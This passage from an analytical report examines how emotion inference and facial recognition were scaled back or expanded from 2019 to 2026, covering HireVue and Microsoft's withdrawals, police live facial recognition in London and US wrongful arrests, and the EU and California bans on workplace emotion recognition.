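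Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, had already objected to earlier studies of this kind. In one, English speakers in India labelled the emotions in YouTube clips, and researchers trained a network on the labels and applied it to more than six million videos. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt, so the network could only extend the labellers' beliefs to more videos. The objection is weaker for the reaction videos, where researchers were predicting what people felt rather than what others saw in them.

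Barrett also pointed to a search by other researchers that collected more than seven million images of faces using emotion words in six languages. Only 35 facial configurations appeared in all six, and none was a classic expression. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, examined 604 photographs of actors playing detailed scenes. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise came with the expected faces at even moderate rates. But the photographs show how actors portray emotions, which may differ from how people look when they feel them.

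By the mid-2020s, good evidence supported both the defenders' claim that faces carry information about emotion and the critics' claim that a single label for a single face is often wrong. The commercial products of 2019 relied on more than the defenders had shown. Microsoft's website, for example, had described emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", a stronger claim than the one in the 2019 reply to Barrett and colleagues.

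### HireVue drops the face

HireVue was a large target. It had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to SHRM, the American association of human resources managers. The main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Barrett and colleagues publish their review |
| 9 August 2019 | Illinois's governor signs a law on AI in video interviews |
| 6 November 2019 | EPIC complains to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator |
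| 1 January 2020 | The Illinois law takes effect |
| March 2020 | HireVue removes facial analysis from its assessments |
| 12 January 2021 | HireVue announces the removal |

The Illinois law let employers keep using the software, but they had to tell applicants that AI would evaluate their video, explain in general terms how it worked, and get their consent. They also had to delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asked. HireVue said it supported the law, which is understandable because applicants who want the job have little choice but to consent.

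EPIC's complaint was more threatening. It accused HireVue of unfair practices because applicants could not see, challenge or opt out of their scores. It also accused the company of deception for denying that it used facial recognition while it analysed faces. The denial was correct in the usual sense of the term, since HireVue was not trying to identify anyone, but EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that includes software predicting emotions from facial geometry.

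The FTC never announced a case against HireVue. EPIC's file on the complaint lists no ruling or settlement, and its January 2021 statement on the removal mentions no FTC action. The agency does not usually disclose its investigations, so it may have questioned HireVue privately, but no public order, fine or settlement explains the company's decision.

HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because its software for analysing language had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value", in words quoted by SHRM. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

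Those numbers seem inconsistent with HireVue's earlier statement that the face accounted for 10% to 30% of a score. Both could be true if, as Zuloaga told SHRM, people's words and facial expressions usually agree. Interviewers who mark applicants on both answers and smiles would reach much the same results if they ignored the smiles, provided the best answers nearly always came with them. Facial scoring would then matter mainly for people whose expressions did not match their words. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that facial expressions vary with culture and disability, so those people probably included some of the applicants critics were most worried about.

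HireVue removed the feature four months after the complaint and announced the removal ten months after that. EPIC (2021) described the removal as a response to public outcry and incorrectly placed it a year after the complaint. Kahn dates the announcement to 2020, but HireVue's own post, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), is dated January 2021. If HireVue had removed the feature mainly to calm the public, it is hard to see why it waited ten months to say so. A company worried about legal exposure might well have removed it quietly.

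Kevin Parker, the chief executive, gave an explanation that combines the two accounts. He told SHRM that the visual part was contributing less and less, until it "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people", and he told Kahn much the same. By his explanation, the feature might have survived if it had greatly improved the forecasts or, at least for a while, if nobody had objected to it.

The press may have mattered as much as the FTC. On 30 October 2019, a week before the complaint, a headline in Inc. magazine named Delta among the companies using face scanning to choose staff and said critics called the practice "digital snake oil". An airline sells tickets to the public, so it has more reason than a police supplier to dislike such a headline. But there is no record of customers cancelling because of the headline. Only about 20% of HireVue's customers were using the automated scoring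 in January 2021. If that share applied to all 700, about 140 employers were using it, and the others had people watch the videos.

HireVue released the results of an outside audit with the announcement. According to HireVue (2021), the audit concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one typical set of assessments for early-career applicants after HireVue had removed the facial analysis, so the audit could not show whether that feature was fair.

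### Other vendors faced the same criticism

HireVue made its decision before the June 2020 protests, before applicants brought a lawsuit in 2022 under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and before the European Union's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools began to apply in February 2025. None of these events could have caused the decision, although HireVue could already have feared such a lawsuit. The review, the press coverage, the Illinois law and EPIC's complaint all came before the removal. The company's own research presumably did too, although HireVue has not published it with dates.

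Retorio, a Munich start-up that competed with HireVue, was still selling software in early 2021 that inferred personality from video, including facial expressions. Reporters at the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested it by filming an actress giving the same answers in different outfits. Her personality scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookshelf to the background also changed the results. Retorio had access to the same scientific literature as HireVue but faced no complaint to the FTC and far less publicity. This suggests the literature alone was not enough to make a vendor stop, though comparing two companies in different countries is a weak test.

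On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotions, or attributes such as gender and age. These features closed to new customers immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. The company kept some of these abilities for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The app also analyzes people other than the user, but not so that an employer can score them.

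Scientific criticism was probably the main reason for Microsoft's decision. The company's stated reasons closely match the criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review, which used its product as an example of the mistake the review described. Expected regulation may also have contributed. In June 2021, while lawmakers were debating the AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with few exceptions. A lack of customers could also have made the decision easier, but Microsoft has published no sales figures for the feature.

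The critique did not lead every company to drop emotion scoring. Amazon had access to the same research as Microsoft but kept offering emotion labels in Rekognition, with a warning in the documentation that they describe a face's appearance and do not determine what the person feels.

In April 2022 Protocol reported that the video call company Zoom was considering emotion detection. That month Zoom also launched a tool that analysed sales calls, including their sentiment. In May, the campaign group Fight for the Future and more than two dozen other organisations, including EPIC, asked Zoom to abandon any plan to read users' emotions. They argued that the technology was pseudoscience and would discriminate against people with disabilities and people from some cultures. Zoom had no face-scoring product to withdraw, so this case does not count as a retreat.

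On 26 October 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said of these technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the office had not seen any that met the requirements of data protection law. The warning was not a ban, and it came more than two years after HireVue had acted and four months after Microsoft had.

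In hiring, automated scoring mostly shifted from applicants' faces to their words and voices. HireVue still scored applicants by machine, mainly from transcripts of their answers and to a small extent from pauses and tone of voice, and it told Kahn that this scoring was becoming more popular. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) also reported that intonation and behaviour still counted. Applicants no longer had their facial expressions scored, but they still could not see their scores.

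There is less evidence that emotion scoring left classrooms. The Chinese ministry's promise concerned facial recognition in general, more schools were adopting the Hong Kong product when CNN reported on it, and Intel's system had not reached the market. Pupils also had less power than job applicants to force a change. A large employer could worry about losing good candidates, but pupils had to attend school whatever software it chose.

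## Police facial recognition grows again, 2021 to 2026

By the time Microsoft withdrew its emotion labels in June 2022, police use of facial recognition was growing again. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used live facial recognition three times in 2020, never in 2021, six times in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using it. In the United States, where most police had never stopped using facial recognition to search stored photographs, two of the places that had banned the technology let officers use it again.

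### Better software and looser bans

The software had become better at finding the right face. In 2018 NIST, the American standards agency, reported that the best programs failed in about 0.2% of searches of a large photograph database, compared with 4% in 2014. NEC, which supplies the Met, reported that its failure rate in NIST's searches of 12 million people fell from 0.5% in 2019 to 0.22% in 2021. Most of the images were again clear photographs rather than frames from a shop's video.

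Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NEC's software with live cameras and published the results in 2023. At the recommended threshold, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist. At lower thresholds, it produced more false matches for Black people than for others, so NPL advised police not to go below the recommended one. The Court of Appeal had faulted South Wales Police in 2020 for failing to check for this kind of bias.

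In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically approved it. Early the next year, Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning … and keeps turning* described a bill to replace the ban with conditions. A match could not serve as probable cause for a warrant, and police could use only an algorithm that NIST had found at least 98% accurate. Supporters wanted police to have the technology for solving crimes, and offered the conditions to address privacy concerns. The bill passed and took effect on 1 July 2022. The 98% requirement covers only how often the software finds a person who is in the database, not how often it matches a stranger.

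New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. On 21 July 2022 its council voted four to two to let police use it when investigating violent crime. The police chief had pushed for the change, and supporters pointed to a rise in killings and a shortage of officers. Politico reported in 2023 that police had made 15 searches in about a year, of which nine found no match and three matched the wrong person. The city kept the technology despite these results.

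New Orleans officers also went beyond what the city council had allowed. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private camera network, Project NOLA, had been sending live alerts to officers' phones for about two years, although the 2022 rules did not permit live scanning. The police superintendent had halted the alerts a few weeks before the report. Fear of crime seems to have mattered more than better software in New Orleans, while in Virginia lawmakers could use the accuracy tests as a condition in their bill.

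### Cameras in London and beyond

According to *England*, a 2026 article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, 14 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales have used live facial recognition. Four of them, Cambridgeshire, Hampshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley, had started in the previous six months. In January 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, promised 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50.

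The Met is by far the heaviest user. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports that the force had made more than 2,100 arrests with live cameras by April 2026, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that about 1,000 of the first 1,400 people arrested were later charged or cautioned.

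Garbett instead emphasises the 925 people whom officers stopped after alerts in 2025 without taking further action. Officers arrested another 1,130. Few of the 925 can have been false matches, since the Met counted only 12. Many were presumably people under court orders whom officers checked and found to be complying. Even so, police had stopped them in the street and kept no record that they could show an employer if they were late for work.

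Arrest rates vary widely between forces. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 faces. The Met made about one arrest for every 2,700 faces in 2025. Statewatch reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, but this is hard to reconcile with the Met's own numbers, which include 173 arrests in Croydon alone between October and March.

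### How many alerts are wrong

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on the threshold, the length of the watchlist and the number of wanted people who walk past. NPL estimated one false match for every 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one for every 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The software compares each face with every entry on the list, so a list ten times as long gives ten times as many chances of a false match.

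Suppose 60,000 people walk past, and the cameras find 90% of those who are on the list. The longer list produces about ten false alerts and the shorter list about one:

| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right, with ten false alerts | The same, with one false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 18 | 64% | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 47% | 90% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |

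The software performs equally well in every row, and its alerts become less reliable only because fewer wanted people walk past. A police force can therefore improve its results by choosing the place and the watchlist carefully. Garbett found that nearly every Met watchlist was longer than the one before it, though a longer list does contain more people the cameras might find.

The Met's rate of 12 false alerts in three million faces, or one in 250,000, is much lower than NPL's estimates, probably because the force uses a stricter threshold. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 60,000 would produce a false alert about one time in four.

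*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police spent £320,000 on a facial recognition trial in London. The cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and made one false match, a rate about as low as the Met's, but no arrests came directly from the technology.

The Met's cameras wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Four of the ten were not stopped, and nobody was arrested. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the racial imbalance, even with so few cases. If half of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would have been Black only about 5% of the time, and Black people make up less than a seventh of London's population. The Met tends to use the cameras in areas with more Black residents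 than average, which would account for part of the imbalance.

### The crime figures for Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London, instead of using vans. Officers switched them on for 24 operations and made 173 arrests, with one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years.

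The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. These figures are much weaker evidence than the arrests, because the Met gave no figures for a similar area without cameras. For example, if Croydon's crimes had fallen from 2,000 to 1,790, which is 10.5%, while those in a similar town centre without cameras had fallen from 2,000 to 1,840, the cameras might explain only about 50 of Croydon's 210 fewer crimes.

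The previous year was also a poor baseline, because police vans had already been scanning faces in Croydon. The Met chose the area partly because it was a crime hotspot, and a place chosen after a bad year will often improve anyway. Based on one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, roughly 2% of the time. They might still have deterred crime while they were off, because thieves may not know when they are on.

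Arresting 173 wanted people could well have prevented some crimes, particularly as 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had happened in Croydon, but the published figures don't show how many. The pilot had no comparison districts, unlike Shreveport's trial of crime forecasts. The Met told Statewatch that information about the pilot would appear in its annual report, due around October 2026.

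### Phones and stored photographs

More forces are adopting phone apps that check a person's identity, usually when they have refused to give a name or seem to have given a false one. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that South Wales, Gwent and Merseyside police use such apps, and that Merseyside had put one on 125 phones in a pilot area. West Midlands Police has begun searching with images from officers' body-worn cameras, and its ethics committee has heard about the possible use of drones. The Home Office said it had no plans for a national rollout of the phone apps.

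When officers scan faces with a phone app, bias can enter through their choice of whom to scan, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, gives the force's figures for 2025. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested in the area. The force said it was reviewing its approach.

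Searches of stored photographs get less attention than live cameras but probably carry a greater risk of wrongful arrest, because the images are worse and no officer can check the person's ID on the spot. In December 2025 NPL published a test of the software British police use for these searches. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold for a match in September 2024 to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision a month later after officers complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

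Police inspectors found related problems in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and required further enquiries. Others uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

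### A court victory and a promised law

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, a Met camera matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued. They argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The same argument had succeeded against South Wales Police in 2020.

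Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the Met had rewritten the policy in September 2024. It now allows live cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets rules for watchlists and requires officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate. The judges found that these limits fixed the faults in the South Wales rules. They did not decide whether live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or whether the policy was disproportionate, because Thompson and Carlo had not argued either point. *The legality of police live facial recognition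 policy* (Page, 2026) also notes how much the narrow challenge left unanswered.

The Met expanded its use of live facial recognition soon afterwards. In May it used the technology to police a protest for the first time, at a far-right rally. In June it announced fixed cameras for Soho and the West End by the end of the year, and mentioned the court victory in the announcement, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that cameras are due on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, in December 2026.

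No British law deals specifically with police facial recognition. The government consulted the public on one from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks. The response came on 4 November, almost six months late. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the plan:

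- A specific law will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be present.
- An independent watchdog will be able to ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules.
- Independent testers will have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- Businesses that use facial recognition against crime, including shops, will have their own legal code.

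The announcement repeated the claim that crime had fallen in Croydon, without giving a comparison area. It also promised a new algorithm, starting in 2027, for searching stored photographs. The Home Office says independent tests of the algorithm found no bias.

The requirement that wanted people "could be present" may restrict very little, because someone wanted by the police could nearly always be on a busy London street. Much will depend on how the law defines proportionate use, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists that definition among the missing details. The commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked whether the watchdog would have enough money. By 17 November the bill had not reached Parliament.

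### Whether permission helps a use to grow

Ministers have been open about wanting rules that encourage the police to use facial recognition. When the consultation began, a minister told Parliament that the government wanted to "support its adoption with a clearer legal framework" (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) also describes the planned powers as supporting adoption. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that existing law gave the police too little confidence to use the technology where appropriate, and the public too little confidence that the police used it responsibly.

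Scotland offers some support for this view. Its police have not adopted live facial recognition and do not expect a detailed business case before 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation*. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, warned that any use without a specific law would be highly contested. He also doubts that the technology works as well as police claim, so the missing law is not the only obstacle.

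In England, however, the Met's largest jump, from 23 deployments to 180, came in 2024, before the court victory and before the government had proposed a law. The Met was writing its own rules and had political support. After riots in the summer of 2024, the prime minister promised wider use of facial recognition, and the government later paid for facial recognition vans. Legal permission probably matters most where a ban or a lost court case has stopped police, as in Virginia and South Wales. Elsewhere, it makes expansion safer for police who already want it and can protect them from later lawsuits.

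### Clearview and the immigration agencies

Clearview AI, which built its database by copying photographs from websites, lost its private customers but continued to serve police. In May 2022 it settled an ACLU lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting people's face data. Clearview agreed to permanently stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop selling it to police and other public agencies in Illinois for five years. Police in the other 49 states could keep using it. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches.

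In a separate class action, a federal judge approved an unusual settlement in March 2025. Clearview lacked the cash to pay everyone whose face it had collected, so the settlement gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. This meant that people who had objected to the database would benefit financially if its sales grew.

Federal agencies became important customers. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully, signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview. Immigration officers also received Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person in the street and searches government databases. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and later reported on an official document under which people could not refuse a scan and the government could keep the photographs for 15 years.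 The app uses software from NEC, which also supplies the Met.

Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that Customs and Border Protection is extending face scans to all foreign travellers at American borders during 2026. Congressional researchers found in May that federal use was growing quickly with no comprehensive law regulating it. A person scanned at a border or during an immigration stop has little chance to object and may not be eligible to vote.

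### Arrests of the wrong person

In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a face from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which suggested an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Detroit police showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and the contractor picked him. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

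The line-up added almost no evidence beyond the match, because the software searches for people who look like the person in the video. A witness shown its best candidate will probably see a resemblance whether or not the candidate is guilty. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and the city settled on 28 June 2024. It paid $300,000 and accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years:

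- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result.
- They may not use a match to build a photo line-up unless other evidence links the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

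Detroit kept using facial recognition. Wrongful arrests continued elsewhere, and The Washington Post had counted at least eight by January 2025. The true number could be much higher, because defendants often never learn that software first identified them as suspects. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two more suits over false matches in 2026, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June.

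In 2025 Milwaukee's police department considered giving a company 2.5 million booking photographs in exchange for free access to facial recognition, and residents objected at public meetings. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that the department had banned the technology by September 2026, though past searches still affect criminal cases. Public opposition seems to explain the ban better than litigation does.

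On 25 September 2026, five Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition and withhold some grants from states and cities that do not pass a matching ban. Earlier versions had failed since 2020. Unless this one passes, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### What the European Union forbids

The EU's AI Act restricts police more than any American federal law does. Since 2 February 2025 it has forbidden live facial recognition for law enforcement in places open to the public, with exceptions for three purposes:

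- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a sentence of at least four years

The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law allowing them. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use, although in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

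The Met usually uses a long list of people wanted for many kinds of offence, which would not qualify. Garbett complains that the Met's cameras lead mainly to arrests for theft, which is not a listed crime.

Searching stored footage remains legal under the Act, as a "high-risk" use with its own safeguards. In October 2026, French police were using facial recognition to identify rioters and had access to footage from 80,000 cameras, according to reports that Crow's Nest collected. The Act bans building face databases by copying images indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. The Dutch data protection authority had already fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers in the EU and that EU law did not apply to it.

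### Why lawsuits led to rules

Most of these lawsuits concerned how police used facial recognition, so better procedures could satisfy the court. South Wales Police lost because its rules were too loose, and the Met won after tightening its own. Williams complained that officers had treated a lead as proof, and Detroit could promise to stop doing that and keep the software. A total ban would have required a court to find that no rules could make the searches lawful, and no claimant in these cases asked for that finding.

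Police were also willing to accept conditions because they wanted to keep the technology. Detroit's police believed facial recognition helped them solve crimes, so they had a reason to accept more training and paperwork. The Met also wanted to keep it, and could point to arrests that the public would recognise as useful. Houston's school board, by contrast, had stopped renewing its contract for teacher scores before the lawsuit ended, so it lost little by giving them up. Conditions could not have saved Robodebt, because the unlawful step, averaging a year's income, was what made the scheme so cheap to run.

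Clearview's private customers are the main exception. Illinois's privacy law made it unlawful to collect the face data without consent, and better accuracy or procedures could not have fixed that. A lawsuit can end a use of facial recognition when the law forbids collecting the data, but few places have such a law, and Illinois's does not cover police departments.

Litigation may also have indirect effects, which are harder to date. Supporters of the moratorium bill cite the ACLU's 2026 cases. The Guardian, Big Brother Watch and the police inspectors have since added evidence of bias that Thompson and Carlo did not use. Thompson and Carlo made no claim under the equality duty, one of the grounds on which Bridges won in 2020, and another claimant could still bring one.

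## Emotion inference and scoring continue in other products, 2022 to 2026

Lawsuits over police facial recognition mostly led to rules about how officers may use it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. Other products that rate moods or forecast behaviour have kept spreading, and several fall just outside the ban.

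### What the EU ban covers

The ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. It binds both the companies that sell these systems and the organisations that use them. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, dated 4 February 2025, interprets the ban's terms broadly, though only the courts can settle what they mean.

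The workplace ban covers hiring, so an employer may not score the emotions of an applicant in a video interview or a new employee on probation. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a video call. Education includes admission tests, and a school may not use software that infers pupils' interest or attention from their faces. Concluding from an employee's smile that she is happy counts as inferring an emotion, but detecting the smile alone does not. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that vendors could exploit this distinction by claiming that their software detects only the smile.

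The Commission's original proposal in April 2021 did not include the ban, and the European Parliament added one for workplaces in June 2023. The Act's preamble cites the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of emotion recognition, which are three of the four criteria in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. The guidelines also cite that review, so scientific criticism helped to justify the law. But it cannot explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a shop than in an office. The Commission explains this limit by the power that employers and schools have over people, so a supermarket may analyse its customers' emotions but not its cashiers'.

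The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception allows uses such as tools that help an autistic employee, but not software that looks for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure whether staff are bored only where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, for example when they operate heavy machinery, and may not use the data to judge how well they work.

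The ban does not cover written text because it applies only to inferences from biometric data, as does the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The distinction does not depend on which method is more accurate or on what the employer does with the result. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the tone of an article, and its guidelines do not cover transcripts that software makes from recorded calls. Analysing such a transcript is probably legal, since the emotion would be inferred from the words alone.

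Other cases are also uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether the emotion ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. It also notes that nobody has explained how a mood differs from an emotion.

### No known fines so far

Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's overview, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. About 14 months after the ban began, *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece in the trade publication UC Today, reported that people were filing complaints but that the first major case was still to come. It also accused vendors of staying quiet in the hope that nobody would enforce the rule. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the emotion ban since then.

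A lack of fines is weak evidence about compliance. Vendors may have switched the feature off for European customers, or regulators may not have looked for violations. Enforcement is also divided among national authorities with very different experience. In Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission, which mostly handles employment disputes, is responsible.

The clearest penalty for this kind of software came in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and staff in recorded calls. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. European regulators could therefore use data protection law against emotion recognition in call centres three years before the ban took effect.

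### California's AB 1883

California passed a similar law, Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Two days later, Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, wrote that the bill was still awaiting his decision. However, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the new laws, and GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 853 of the state's laws for 2026. The text sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

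California will bar employers, including state and local government, from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the ban as covering predictions from biometric data, but the enacted text has no such limit. The law defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data or communications by means other than a person's direct observation. That definition seems to include emails and call transcripts, which makes the law broader than the EU's in that respect. However, it is narrower in its coverage of people, because it protects employees and does not mention applicants.

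| Use of AI | EU ban | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an applicant's enthusiasm from a video interview | Banned | Probably allowed |
| Rating an employee's mood from tone of voice | Banned | Banned |
| Rating an employee's mood from a transcript | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Rating a customer's anger from tone of voice | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Warning a lorry driver who is falling asleep | Allowed | Allowed |
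| Inferring a pupil's boredom from the face | Banned | Not covered |

The bill would originally also have restricted facial recognition at work, barred employers from using surveillance to infer a worker's religion or disability, and let employees sue, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Lawmakers removed these provisions, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They kept the ban on inferring emotions throughout, which suggests that employers found it easier to accept.

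The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. For a call centre that rates the mood of 300 employees who each take 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $150,000 if each employee counts as one violation, or $6 million a day if each call does. The safety exception is looser than the EU's because the employer does not have to show that the tool is necessary.

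Newsom signed three other laws on AI and surveillance at work on the same day. One of them, Senate Bill 947, covers every kind of scoring. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If employers rely mainly on one, a person must find other information that supports the decision.

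### Scoring every call

Sentiment analysis is common in British call centres, where neither law applies. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025. They found that 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, which they say typically includes sentiment analysis. The share of workers whose mood or tone the software rates is probably somewhat lower, since the survey figure is for recording.

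Managers used to listen to a sample of each worker's calls, and software can now score all of them. Scoring every call should give a fairer average if the scores are sound, because a supervisor who hears five of a worker's 800 calls in a month could easily pick a bad day. But it does not correct a consistent error, such as marking down a particular accent, because that error affects every call.

Union representatives at eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that the scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. That was the highest figure any of them reported, and it comes from interviews, not from the survey or pay records. Some workers had seen unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Workers could not see the scoring criteria, and many managers did not understand them well. Workers resented the software less where they could ask a manager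 to correct a score.

The companies usually told staff that the software analysed only the content of a conversation, but the union representatives suspected that it also judged tone. In the EU, the product's legality would probably depend on whether it judged tone. Workers cannot find this out, so a regulator would have to inspect the software. An employer could still use emotion recognition for private training if the results never reached human resources or influenced promotion.

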